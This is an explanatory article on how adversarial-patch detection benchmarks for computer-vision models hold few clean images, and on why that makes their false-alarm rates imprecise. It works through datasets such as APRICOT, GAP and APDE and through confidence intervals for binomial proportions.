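# False-Alarm Rates on Clean Images in Adversarial-Patch Detection Benchmarks

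## Adversarial patches, patch detectors and false alarms

An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually small enough to print on a sticker or a sheet of card, that causes a computer-vision model to misread images in which it appears. A patch detector is a program that protects such a model by examining each incoming image and raising an alarm when it finds signs of a patch. An image is attacked if it contains an adversarial patch, whether added digitally or photographed in the scene, and clean if it does not. The detector can miss a patch, and it can also raise a false alarm on a clean image. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags as attacked. Measuring it therefore requires clean images, but many test collections for patch detectors contain few of them.

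### What a patch does

Adversarial patches go back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017), in which Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table and ran the picture through VGG16, a widely used image classifier, which labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

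To make the sticker, Brown and colleagues pasted a trial pattern into many training photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's average confidence in the wrong answer. In symbols, they looked for the patch

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch p into the image x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation. The average E runs over images, locations and transformations. That is why the finished patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

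Earlier attacks mostly changed every pixel of an image, each by no more than a small fixed amount, so that a person would not notice. This normally requires direct access to the image file. A patch can change one region by any amount and leaves the rest of the image alone, which makes it conspicuous but also printable. Most patch detectors search for this concentrated disturbance.

Adversarial patches are less effective when printed and photographed than when pasted into an image digitally. For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, with the patch generally filling about 2% of the image. The patches were meant to make object detectors, models that draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture, report objects that did not exist. One common object detector reported something at the patch in 77%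 of cases when the patches were pasted in digitally, compared with 38% in the photographs. Size probably accounts for part of the gap, because the pasted patches covered between 5% and 25% of the image. A picture whose patch fails to fool the object detector still counts as an attacked image here, because a patch detector's task is to notice the patch whether or not it works.

Pasting a patch into a photograph is easy, and many tests rely on it. The tester makes one or more test images from an original photograph, called the source image: a clean copy, perhaps a copy with random noise, and copies with a patch. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) used 100 untouched photographs and the same 100 with a patch added in the digital part of its evaluation.

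### Declaring, locating, repairing

Defences against patches do up to three jobs. They can give a yes-or-no answer on whether an image has been attacked, mark the pixels the patch covers, and remove the patch's influence, for instance by masking the region, smoothing it, or inpainting it (filling it with plausible picture content). Published scores often refer to different jobs. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, credits Hayes with a patch defence that uses inpainting and was inspired by digital watermark removal.

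*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defence for robot arms that separates detection from repair. It protects models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The defence compares the arm's true position, measured by sensors in the joints, with the position indicated by the model's visual features, and declares an attack if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold. It looks for the regions that contribute most to the discrepancy only after declaring an attack, then hides them from the model one at a time until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or a preset masking limit is reached. A false alarm would therefore trigger a search and a repair on an image that needs neither.

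*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on a common set of attacks. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which located patches with only average accuracy. Neither result is a false-alarm rate. A repair method may erase harmless background from a clean image without ever classifying the image as a whole.

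Comparing such methods as detectors requires adding a rule for when they have raised an alarm. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, added one for Jedi, which masks regions of unusually high entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixels are. They counted an alarm whenever masking the image changed the guarded model's output. Under that rule, a mask over a clean image is not a false alarm if the output stays the same. Counting every mask as an alarm would give Jedi a higher false-alarm rate.

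### From image to alarm

SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues' own detector, looks for patches in the responses of the guarded model's first layer. It sums those responses into a single grid, then keeps only the positions whose response reaches a given fraction of the maximum. It repeats this for 20 fractions from 0 to 0.95. At each step it groups the remaining positions into clusters and records four numbers: how many positions remain, how many clusters they form, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster. A patch tends to produce a dense group of strong responses, so these numbers change differently from step to step when one is present. A small neural network takes all 80 numbers and returns a single value between 0 and 1.

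A detector gives each image a detection score, and a higher score means the image is more likely to have been attacked. The alarm threshold is the score above which the detector declares the image attacked. If the threshold is 0.70, a photograph that scores 0.83 raises an alarm and one that scores 0.41 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more patches but also causes more false alarms on clean images.

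Ideally, developers choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of clean images used only for this purpose and kept out of the final test. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes the procedure for models that handle images and text together. The developers score the calibration images and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 2%, scores above it. They need no attacked images, which suits a defender who cannot know what the next attack will look like.

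Some detectors have a false-alarm rate but no single threshold that an operator can move to trade false alarms against missed patches. One is X-Detect, which Hofman and colleagues designed for shops. It alters the conditions the attacker planned for, classifies the main object in the scene again, and raises an alarm if the new label differs from the guarded model's.

### An invented detector

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 7,600 of 8,000 attacked images and on 24 of 800 clean ones. The detector and its results are invented, but the totals of 8,000 and 800 come from the ImageNet test split in *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026).

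| | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7,600 (true positives) | 24 (false positives) |
| No alarm | 400 (false negatives) | 776 (true negatives) |
| Total | 8,000 | 800 |

Attacked images are the positive class, so "positive" in the table means "declared attacked". The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of attacked images that the detector declares attacked, which is 7,600 / 8,000, or 95%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of clean images that it declares attacked, which is 24 / 800, or 3%.

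In this literature, "false positive" can also have its ordinary object-detection meaning, a box that matches no real object. One photograph can contain several. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) count these boxes as false positives and separately define a "false alert rate" as the percentage of clean images that trigger an alert, which is the false-alarm rate as defined here.

Both rates are measured at a single alarm threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Suppose a test has two attacked images, scoring 0.9 and 0.5, and two clean ones, scoring 0.6 and 0.2. With the threshold above 0.9, no image raises an alarm, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Below 0.9, one attacked image is caught and the curve rises halfway. Below 0.6, a clean image raises a false alarm and the curve moves halfway to the right. Below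 0.5, the second attacked image is caught and the curve reaches the top. Below 0.2, the second clean image raises a false alarm and the curve ends in the top right corner.

The area under these steps, the AUC, is 0.75. It equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Here the attacked image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs. In the fourth, it scores 0.5 and the clean image scores 0.6. A detector that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUC of 1, and one that scored images at random would have an expected AUC of 0.5.

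### What a false alarm costs

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every frame is clean and the hypothetical detector errs on 3% of them, it raises 3,240 false alarms an hour, counting each frame separately. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms probably come in runs, and a system that merges consecutive alarms would register fewer events. If the runs averaged 30 frames, it would register 108 events an hour.

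On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, Xiang and Mittal measured false alert rates between 1.4% and 1.7%, depending on the object detector they protected. Over an hour of clean video at 30 frames a second, those rates would produce about 1,500 to 1,800 alarms before merging. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking only some video frames, partly to reduce false alerts, but they tested single images.

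The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. In Wang and colleagues' robot defence, it triggers masking, and false alarms appear to do little harm. Their detector raised false alarms on an average of 1.7% of clean frames for one robot model and 0.9% for another. In simulated tasks without an attack, success rates with and without the defence stayed within three percentage points of each other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs per group of tasks.

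False alarms are more disruptive when the system responds by stopping. When DetectorGuard raises an alert, the guarded model withholds its predictions, and Xiang and Mittal propose that a self-driving car could then return control to the driver. No driver would tolerate a hundred such handovers an hour. Braunegg and colleagues warn that a patch on the road could make a car brake for a vehicle that is not there. If a car braked whenever its patch detector raised an alert, a false alarm would cause the same needless stop without an attacker.

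In other settings, a person receives the alarm. Hofman and colleagues built their detector for shopping carts that recognise products by camera. A thief might stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the cart registers it as a carton of milk. A false alarm can lead the shop to accuse an honest customer of theft, so the team designed the system to explain each alert.

The 3% false-alarm rate comes from 24 alarms on 800 clean photographs. A different sample of 800 might have produced 17 or 33 alarms, which would be a rate of about 2% or 4%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it covers the true rate a stated share of the time, commonly 95%. Its width depends heavily on the number of clean images, and adding attacked images does not change it.

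Prevalence, the share of images that are attacked, also matters because it affects precision and accuracy. It is 91% in the invented test set, but a camera in a shop or a car will rarely capture a patch. The detection rate uses only the table's column of attacked images and the false-alarm rate only its column of clean images, so adding images of the other kind changes neither rate. Precision, the share of alarms raised on attacked images, uses both columns, as does accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly. Readers of a benchmark result therefore need to know how many clean images the test set contained and what share of the set they made up.

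## Why patch benchmarks hold few clean images

Pasting each of k patches into each of N photographs produces kN attacked images, but there are still only N clean ones. With 2,000 photographs and one patch, the test set has 2,000 images of each kind. With ten patches, it has 20,000 attacked images and the same 2,000 clean ones.

Adding another thousand photographs would bring the totals to 3,000 clean and 30,000 attacked images. The ratio would still be one to ten, but the extra clean images would narrow the confidence interval around the false-alarm rate. Setting aside 60% of the original 2,000 photographs for training would widen the interval, because only 800 clean images would remain for the test, along with 8,000 attacked ones.

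Each further property of the attack that the tester varies multiplies the number of attacked images but not the number of clean ones. To study how patches change a model's internal responses, Byrd Victorica and colleagues took 3,334 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and made three attacked versions of each, with one, two and four patches, for a total of 10,002 attacked images. Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches for their dataset, APDE. They made 88 by running eight attack methods against each of 11 object detectors, and the other six by running five more methods against one or two detectors each.

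Optimising a patch takes much longer than pasting it into a photograph, so Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, published ten ready-made patches for others to use. They optimised each patch over 5,000 rounds against three image classifiers at once, then pasted all ten into the same 5,000 photographs to get 50,000 attacked images. They wanted to measure how often patches fool classifiers, and the imbalance doesn't matter for that purpose because 5,000 clean photographs are plenty for measuring a classifier's ordinary accuracy. Testing a patch detector, however, requires clean images to measure false alarms. Researchers who later built detector benchmarks from these ten patches kept the ratio of one clean image to ten attacked ones.

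### Two datasets from the same ten patches

In 2023, Ojaswee and Agarwal built the earlier of two such benchmarks, described in *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*. They drew 2,000 photographs at random from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They kept each photograph as a clean image and made ten attacked copies of it, one with each patch, for a total of 4,000 clean images and 40,000 attacked ones.

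Ojaswee and Agarwal then retrained four image classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. They trained each classifier on ImageNet photographs with a single patch and tested it on all ten patches. Depending on the classifier and the training patch, average accuracy ranged from 65% to 84% on ImageNet and from 64% to 80% on COCO, which they used only for testing. Accuracy also varied between test patches, with a standard deviation of up to 20 percentage points. They report only average accuracy and its standard deviation, with no false-alarm rate, and do not say how many clean images each test contained.

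Kumar and Agarwal kept the ten patches and the totals in their 2026 dataset but changed where the attacked images come from. From each of ImageNet and COCO, they took 2,000 photographs as clean images and pasted each patch into another 2,000. They used 60% of each group for training, which left 800 clean and 8,000 attacked test images per collection, or 1,600 and 16,000 in total.

In Ojaswee and Agarwal's dataset, a clean image and its attacked copies differ only in the patch, so a detector cannot use scenery to tell them apart. Kumar and Agarwal used different scenes for their clean and attacked images. If they drew both groups at random, the scenery should be similar on average. But they left out the unpatched originals of the attacked images, which would have doubled the number of clean images without new photographs.

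Kumar and Agarwal's detectors use an existing vision network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT), to turn the image into a list of numbers. A simpler classifier then uses those numbers to decide whether the image contains a patch. Of the several classifiers they tried, AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into one decision, did best on familiar patches. A linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts it a few examples at a time, did best on unfamiliar patches.

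In the seen-patch protocol, the detector trains on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images with one patch. The test set has 800 other clean images and 800 other images with the same patch, so it is balanced although the dataset is not. AdaBoost with VGG16 reached an average accuracy of 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can give "a false sense of security", because a defender cannot know what future patches will look like.

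The unseen-patch protocol uses the same training but tests the detector on the other nine patches. The best combination, SGD with ViT, averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Some other combinations did little better than guessing. For example, VGG16 with logistic regression, another simple linear classifier, averaged 55% on ImageNet after training on one of the ten patches.

It is unclear how many clean images went into each accuracy figure for unseen patches. Kumar and Agarwal may have pooled the nine patches, which would set 800 clean images against 7,200 attacked ones, or tested each patch separately with the 800 clean images and averaged the nine results. The standard deviation they print beside each average suggests separate tests. Either way, the nine patches share the same 800 clean images, so testing on more patches adds no clean ones.

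A third protocol adds random noise to both clean and attacked test images. On seen patches, the accuracy of SGD with VGG16 fell from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet. On unseen patches, the accuracy of SGD with ViT fell by five to six percentage points.

The paper's main text reports accuracy for all three protocols but no false-alarm rates. Accuracy alone does not determine the false-alarm rate, because on a balanced test, an average accuracy of 76.9% is compatible with any average false-alarm rate from zero to 46%.

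### Competition over attacks

Dataset builders have good reason to collect many patches. Kumar and Agarwal's detectors did far worse on unfamiliar patches than on familiar ones, so a benchmark with a single patch would be a poor test of how a detector handles new attacks. Variety also helps with training. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, a defence that marks and removes patches, on two datasets in turn, excluding the attack used in the test from both. They scored it by average precision (AP), which here measures how well the object detector SAC protects still finds people. Against one attack, AP was 4% with the original SAC, 63% after retraining on GAP, an older dataset with 25 patches, and 71% after retraining on APDE.

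The same incentive leaves clean images out of the comparison between datasets. Zheng and colleagues list three advantages of APDE over earlier datasets, none of which concerns clean images. It has 94,000 images, compared with 9,266 in GAP and 1,011 in APRICOT. It has 94 types of patch, compared with 25 in GAP and 60 in APRICOT. Its patches were also optimised directly against the object detectors under test, which makes the attacks as strong as possible. Because the image count rises with every patch, a dataset can grow a hundredfold without adding any new scenes.

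Wu, Wang and colleagues also emphasized the attacks when they assembled GAP (*NAPGuard*, 2024). Fifteen of its 25 patches are "naturalistic", meaning they resemble ordinary pictures and are harder to spot. The researchers sorted the test images into three difficulty levels by how well a basic detector located each patch.

Clean images vary in difficulty too. Braunegg and colleagues trained patch detectors for APRICOT and found that the highest-scoring false positives were mostly colourful, highly textured objects. Another of their methods, which flags regions that a network reconstructs badly, tended to make mistakes on foliage. A benchmark could grade its clean photographs, from blank walls to posters and hedges, as GAP grades its patches. This would show where a detector raises false alarms, but it would require a large and varied clean set.

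The next additions to these datasets will probably be more attacks. Zheng and colleagues promise to keep adding attacks and defences to APDE. Kumar and Agarwal plan to extend their dataset with other kinds of image manipulation. If they add no clean images, the share of clean images will fall further.

### Scores computed from attacked images alone

Many benchmarks score how accurately a defence locates the patch. Wu and colleagues argue that only declaring a patch present reduces the task to classification, whereas locating the malicious content helps a later step remove it. This is a good reason to measure location when the aim is repair. Scoring location also lets a benchmark omit clean images, because the score compares the defence's answer with the true position of a patch, which a clean image doesn't have.

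One such score is intersection over union, which APDE averages over images. For image n, let TP be the number of patch pixels that the defence marks, FP the number of other pixels it marks, and FN the number of patch pixels it misses. The average over N images is

NmIoU = (1/N) Σ TPₙ / (FPₙ + TPₙ + FNₙ).

If a patch covers 1,000 pixels and the defence marks 800 of them along with 200 pixels of background, the image scores 800 / (200 + 800 + 200), or 0.67. A clean image has no patch pixels, so TP and FN are both zero. A defence that correctly marks nothing scores 0/0, which is undefined, and a defence that marks one stray pixel scores zero, the same as one that blacks out the whole picture. Including clean images would therefore require a special scoring rule.

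Zheng and colleagues also report a pooled version, which adds up the pixels of all images before dividing. This version can include clean images, but a defence gets no credit for leaving them unmarked, because an unmarked clean image adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator.

GAP's main score, AP@0.5, has a similar effect. The detector draws boxes around suspected patches, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true patch is at least half of the area the two cover together. Boxes drawn on the background count as errors, so the score penalises some false positives, but it can be calculated from attacked images alone. Wu and colleagues also trained their detector on attacked images, using everything outside the patch as examples of harmless content.

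Background regions are a poor substitute for clean images for measuring false-alarm rates. If a hedge triggers the detector, the mistake counts as a false alarm only when the photograph is clean, because an attacked photograph as a whole is still correctly declared attacked.

Error rates for regions are also hard to convert into error rates for images. In one experiment, Braunegg and colleagues resized each APRICOT photograph to 600 by 600 pixels and judged it in windows of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has room for 324 such windows without overlap, nearly all of them free of any patch. If a detector wrongly flagged one clean window in a thousand, and errors in different windows were independent, it would flag at least one window in about 28% of clean images. The true figure would probably be lower because real errors cluster, since windows showing the same hedge look alike. Measuring how much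 lower requires clean images.

### What APDE and GAP contain

All 94,000 images in APDE contain patches, with 1,000 images for each of 94 patches. For patches that hide people from an object detector, Zheng and colleagues selected 1,000 photographs of people from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection used to test pedestrian detection, and attached the patch to every person. For patches that make a detector detect people who are not there, they added the patch to photographs without people.

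Their supplement does test nine defences on photographs without patches, but it measures how the defences affect the object detectors they protect. Without a defence, the 11 detectors found people with an average AP of 92.70%. SAC left that figure unchanged, and Wu and colleagues' NAPGuard lowered it by 0.02 points. DIFFender, which uses an image-generating model to find and replace patches, lowered it to 86.55%. LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, lowered it to 86.64%.

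These losses show how much a defence lowers AP when there is no attack, which anyone choosing a repair method needs to know. They are not false-alarm rates, because a defence can black out part of an empty wall without hiding the people in the picture or changing AP. NAPGuard's tiny loss suggests that it rarely covers people by mistake, but it could still often mark other things.

Wu and colleagues report that GAP has 9,266 images, 5,617 for training and 3,649 for testing, but they do not count the clean ones separately. Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who tested SpaNN on GAP, say that only a few of its images have no patches. They still report false-alarm rates for two of GAP's three difficulty levels, based on those few images.

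### Patches photographed in the scene

For APRICOT, a dataset of photographs of printed patches, Braunegg and colleagues randomly assigned three patches to each volunteer and asked for photographs in at least five public places, at various distances and angles, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers took between 10 and 42 photographs of each patch. Every one of the 1,011 photographs contains exactly one patch, so the dataset has no clean images. The researchers describe physical datasets as much more costly to create than digital ones, and they did not collect a training set because of the cost.

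Zheng and colleagues faced the same constraint on a smaller scale when they built APDE. They printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone under five levels of light, at several distances and from many angles. This produced 540 frames, all of them attacked. Each new condition in a physical test requires another photograph, and a team with limited time will tend to spend it on the attack it wants to study.

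The ideal clean counterpart to a patch image is a second photograph of the same place, from the same camera position and in the same light, with the patch removed. A photographer who plans for this can take down the patch and shoot again immediately, but a later photograph won't match because the scene will have changed. Volunteers took the APRICOT photographs in the summer of 2019, and anyone returning to the same places now would find different light, different passers-by and perhaps different buildings.

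Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding clean images from COCO. About 2.5% of the images would then be attacked, with 39 clean images for each attacked one, which would reverse the usual imbalance. But the COCO images differ from the volunteers' phone photographs in their scenes and cameras as well as in the absence of a patch. They can be used to measure a detector's false-alarm rate on COCO, but that rate may differ from the one in the places where the volunteers took their photographs.

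### Balanced designs

A patch benchmark can include as many clean images as patched ones. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector meant to screen a model's training images for patches planted by an attacker. The detector compares each image with a reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore pictures, and treats a large local error as the sign of a patch. The main test used every image in the test portions of three collections, plus a copy of each with one patch pasted in, so half of the test images were clean.

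AutoDetect's AUC was 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, both collections of everyday photographs, and 0.941 on MilCivVeh, a set of military and civilian vehicle photographs that the team assembled. All three tests were balanced, but MilCivVeh has only 1,456 photographs, and its test portion is smaller still. A false-alarm rate measured on it would therefore be less certain than one measured on a large collection with the same share of clean images.

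A benchmark with many patches can also be balanced. A tester with 2,000 photographs and ten patches could assign one patch at random to each photograph and get 2,000 attacked images, 200 for each patch. The detection rate for each patch would be less precise, because it would rest on 200 images instead of the full design's 2,000. The tester could avoid this by keeping all 20,000 attacked images and adding clean photographs from elsewhere.

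The table sets these designs side by side. For Kumar and Agarwal, it leaves out the images with added noise.

| Benchmark | Clean images | Attacked images | Clean to attacked | Headline metric | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojaswee and Agarwal | 4,000 | 40,000 | 1:10 | Mean accuracy | None |
| Kumar and Agarwal | 4,000 (1,600 for testing) | 40,000 (16,000 for testing) | 1:10 | Mean accuracy | None in the main text |
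| APRICOT | 0 | 1,011 | No clean images | AP and recall for patch boxes | None for whole images |
| GAP | A few | Nearly all of 9,266 | No count given | AP@0.5 for patch boxes | Reported later for SpaNN on two test subsets |
| APDE | 0 | 94,000 | No clean images | AP for people, attack success rate | Not among its metrics; supplement gives AP on clean photographs |
| AutoDetect | One per attacked image | One per clean image | 1:1 | AUC | Not a headline metric |

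Kumar and Agarwal's dataset, the newest in the table, has the same ratio as the one that Ojaswee and Agarwal built three years earlier.

### Avoidable and real scarcity

For digitally pasted patches, the shortage is largely avoidable. Pintor and colleagues note that ImageNet's validation set, the part reserved for checking models during development, holds 50,000 photographs. Kumar and Agarwal used 4,000 of them, half clean and half patched, which left 46,000. In the same paper, they measured the ordinary accuracy of ten image classifiers on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs but tested their patch detectors on only 800 clean ones.

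ImageNet photographs need no new labels to serve as clean images. The dataset dates from 2009, eight years before Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, so a tester can safely assume that its pictures contain none. The tester still has to leave out any photograph used to train the detector or set its alarm threshold.

Testing more clean images takes some defences a long time, but computing time is seldom the deciding factor. PAD, one of the slowest methods in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, needs about 30 seconds per image, so 10,000 extra clean photographs would take it about 83 hours on the same hardware. At that speed, APDE's 37,600 attacked test images would take more than 300 hours, so the clean images would add roughly a quarter to the computing time. A defence that handles ten images a second would process the 10,000 clean images in 17 minutes.

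Clean images are scarce when they must match a particular physical scene, as with APRICOT. They can also be scarce for digital patches when the detector is meant for an unusual setting. Liezenga and colleagues assembled MilCivVeh themselves because large, varied public collections of military images are hard to find. They could train AutoDetect's autoencoder on COCO without losing accuracy on military vehicles, so a defender doesn't have to gather a large clean training set.

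Borrowing clean images for the final test is riskier, because a detector's performance can vary widely between image collections. Liezenga and colleagues also tested PAD, which they adapted to give each image a single score. With the same patch at the same size, its AUC was 0.633 on COCO, 0.725 on VOC2007 and 0.902 on MilCivVeh. AUC depends on attacked as well as clean images, so these figures do not measure how much the false-alarm rate changed. They are still reason enough not to assume that a rate measured on everyday photographs will hold for pictures of tanks. The 46,000 spare ImageNet photographs allow a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate on similar pictures, but a defender who works with other kinds of pictures has to collect clean examples of them.

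## How precisely a small clean set measures the false-alarm rate

The invented detector raised 24 false alarms on 800 clean images, an observed rate of 3%. Suppose those images are a random sample of the pictures that matter to the tester, and that the result for one image has no effect on the result for another. The number of false alarms then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If p is the true false-alarm rate, the observed rate varies from one sample of n clean images to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The tester does not know p and so substitutes the observed rate, p̂, which gives the standard error:

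SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

For 24 alarms in 800 images, a rate of 3%, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 800), or 0.6 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, from 1.8% to 4.2%.

In this formula, n counts only clean images. If a tester increased the attacked images from 8,000 to 80,000, the margin around the 95% detection rate would narrow from about 0.5 points to 0.15, but the interval around the false-alarm rate would still run from 1.8% to 4.2%. Halving the width of the false-alarm interval would take 3,200 clean images, four times as many, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

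The interval accounts only for random error. If the clean images differ from those the detector will receive in use, the measured rate may be biased, and adding more images of the same kind will narrow the interval without correcting any bias.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

If a detector raises no false alarms, its observed false-alarm rate and standard error are both zero, so the textbook confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the test used ten clean images or ten thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same failure in small tests of language models, where a model can get every question right or every question wrong.

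The interval is also unreliable when there are one or two alarms. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives its coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, when there is exactly one alarm in n trials, the interval's upper end is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when n is 592. A test with 592 images produces exactly one alarm about 15% of the time and no alarms about 5% of the time. In both cases the whole interval lies below the true rate, so the detector looks better than it is.

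Coverage climbs back to 94.8% at 953 trials, then falls to 85.2% at 954, where the interval for two alarms no longer reaches the true rate. At 1,876 trials, coverage is still only 89.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues advise against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. That cut-off is too lenient for false-alarm rates, because the intervals' accuracy depends more on the number of alarms than on the number of images. Many textbooks set a minimum for the expected number of alarms, usually five or ten. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed that even this is not enough, because the worst-case coverage in large samples is no better than 87.5% with a minimum of five and 92.6% with a minimum of ten.

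### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. Solving for p gives the two limits, with z = 1.96:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For 24 alarms in 800 images, the interval runs from 2.0% to 4.4%. It extends further above the observed 3% than below it, because the number of alarms varies more when the true rate is higher.

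The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which only 2.5% of tests would produce 24 alarms or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would produce 24 or more. Here the interval runs from 1.9% to 4.4%. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, whereas the Wilson interval came close to its stated coverage. They drew the true values evenly from 0 to 1, so most were far from zero, and the textbook interval is more accurate for such values. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits.

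Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for up to 40 trials. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two alarms and two non-alarms, then applying the textbook formula. For the invented detector, this gives 26 alarms in 804 images and an interval from 2.0% to 4.5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) later found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that most of the alternatives are shorter on average than the textbook interval, except when the true rate is near 0 or 1. A useful detector's false-alarm rate is near 0, where the textbook interval is short because it leaves out rates that the data do not rule out.

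The Wilson interval can miss the true rate when that rate is extremely low. If the true rate is 0.02%, about 15% of tests with 800 clean images will produce at least one false alarm. A single alarm gives a Wilson interval from 0.022% to 0.7%, just above the true rate. This error makes the detector look worse than it is, so it does little harm in ordinary reporting. A tester who has to guarantee coverage should use the Clopper-Pearson interval.

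### SpaNN's clean images on INRIA

A balanced test can still be imprecise. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on INRIA-Person, which has 288 test photographs, and describe their test sets as balanced. They call an attack effective if it makes the object detector miss at least one object it found in the clean photograph, and they report accuracy separately for effective and non-effective attacks. They don't state how many clean images they used to calculate each accuracy, but the accuracies give some indication of the number.

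| Detector | Accuracy, effective attacks | Correct out of 132 | Accuracy, non-effective attacks | Correct out of 444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 0.9015 | 119 | 0.9212 | 409 |
| NAPGuard | 0.6591 | 87 | 0.6081 | 270 |
| Jedi | 0.6894 | 91 | 0.5090 | 226 |
| Themis | 0.8788 | 116 | 0.8176 | 363 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.6742 | 89 | 0.6081 | 270 |

All five accuracies for effective single-patch attacks are multiples of 1/132, to four decimal places. A random four-digit figure would match about 1.3% of the time, so five matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. In a balanced test, 132 images would be 66 attacked and 66 clean. Byrd Victorica and colleagues give the share of effective single-patch attacks as 0.2292, which is 66 out of 288. The accuracies for non-effective attacks fit 444 images, or 222 of each kind, and 66 plus 222 is 288. If the team had compared the 66 effective attacks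 with all 288 clean photographs, the total would have been 354, but no multiple of 1/354 rounds to 0.9015, one of the five accuracies.

These counts are inferred from rounded figures. For two-patch attacks, the accuracies fit 61 effective and 227 non-effective attacks, which again add up to 288, but the published share of effective attacks, 0.2153, corresponds to 62. The team has released its code, where readers can check how many clean images each figure includes.

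If the inference is right, each false alarm changes the rate for effective single-patch attacks by 1.5 percentage points. Two false alarms would give a rate of 3.0%, the same as the invented detector's, but with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 10.4%. The invented test set's interval is about a quarter as wide because it has 800 clean images instead of 66, even though it has ten attacked images for every clean one.

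The GAP test sets are smaller still. Byrd Victorica and colleagues count 828 attacked and 22 clean images at GAP's middle difficulty level, and 584 attacked and 16 clean ones at the hardest. One false alarm raises the measured rate by 4.5 percentage points with 22 clean images and by 6.3 with 16. Their ImageNet test is much larger. They kept 49,000 photographs for evaluation and used those that the guarded classifier labelled correctly.

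### No false alarms

A small clean set will often produce no false alarms at all, even if the detector is mediocre. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarm on n clean images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any false-alarm rate above the bound would have produced at least one alarm more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The table gives the exact bound and the shortcut's estimate for clean sets of the sizes found in patch benchmarks.

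| Clean images | Test | Rule of three | Exact bound after no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | GAP, hardest level | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| 22 | GAP, middle level | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| 66 | SpaNN on INRIA, effective single-patch attacks (inferred) | 4.5% | 4.4% |
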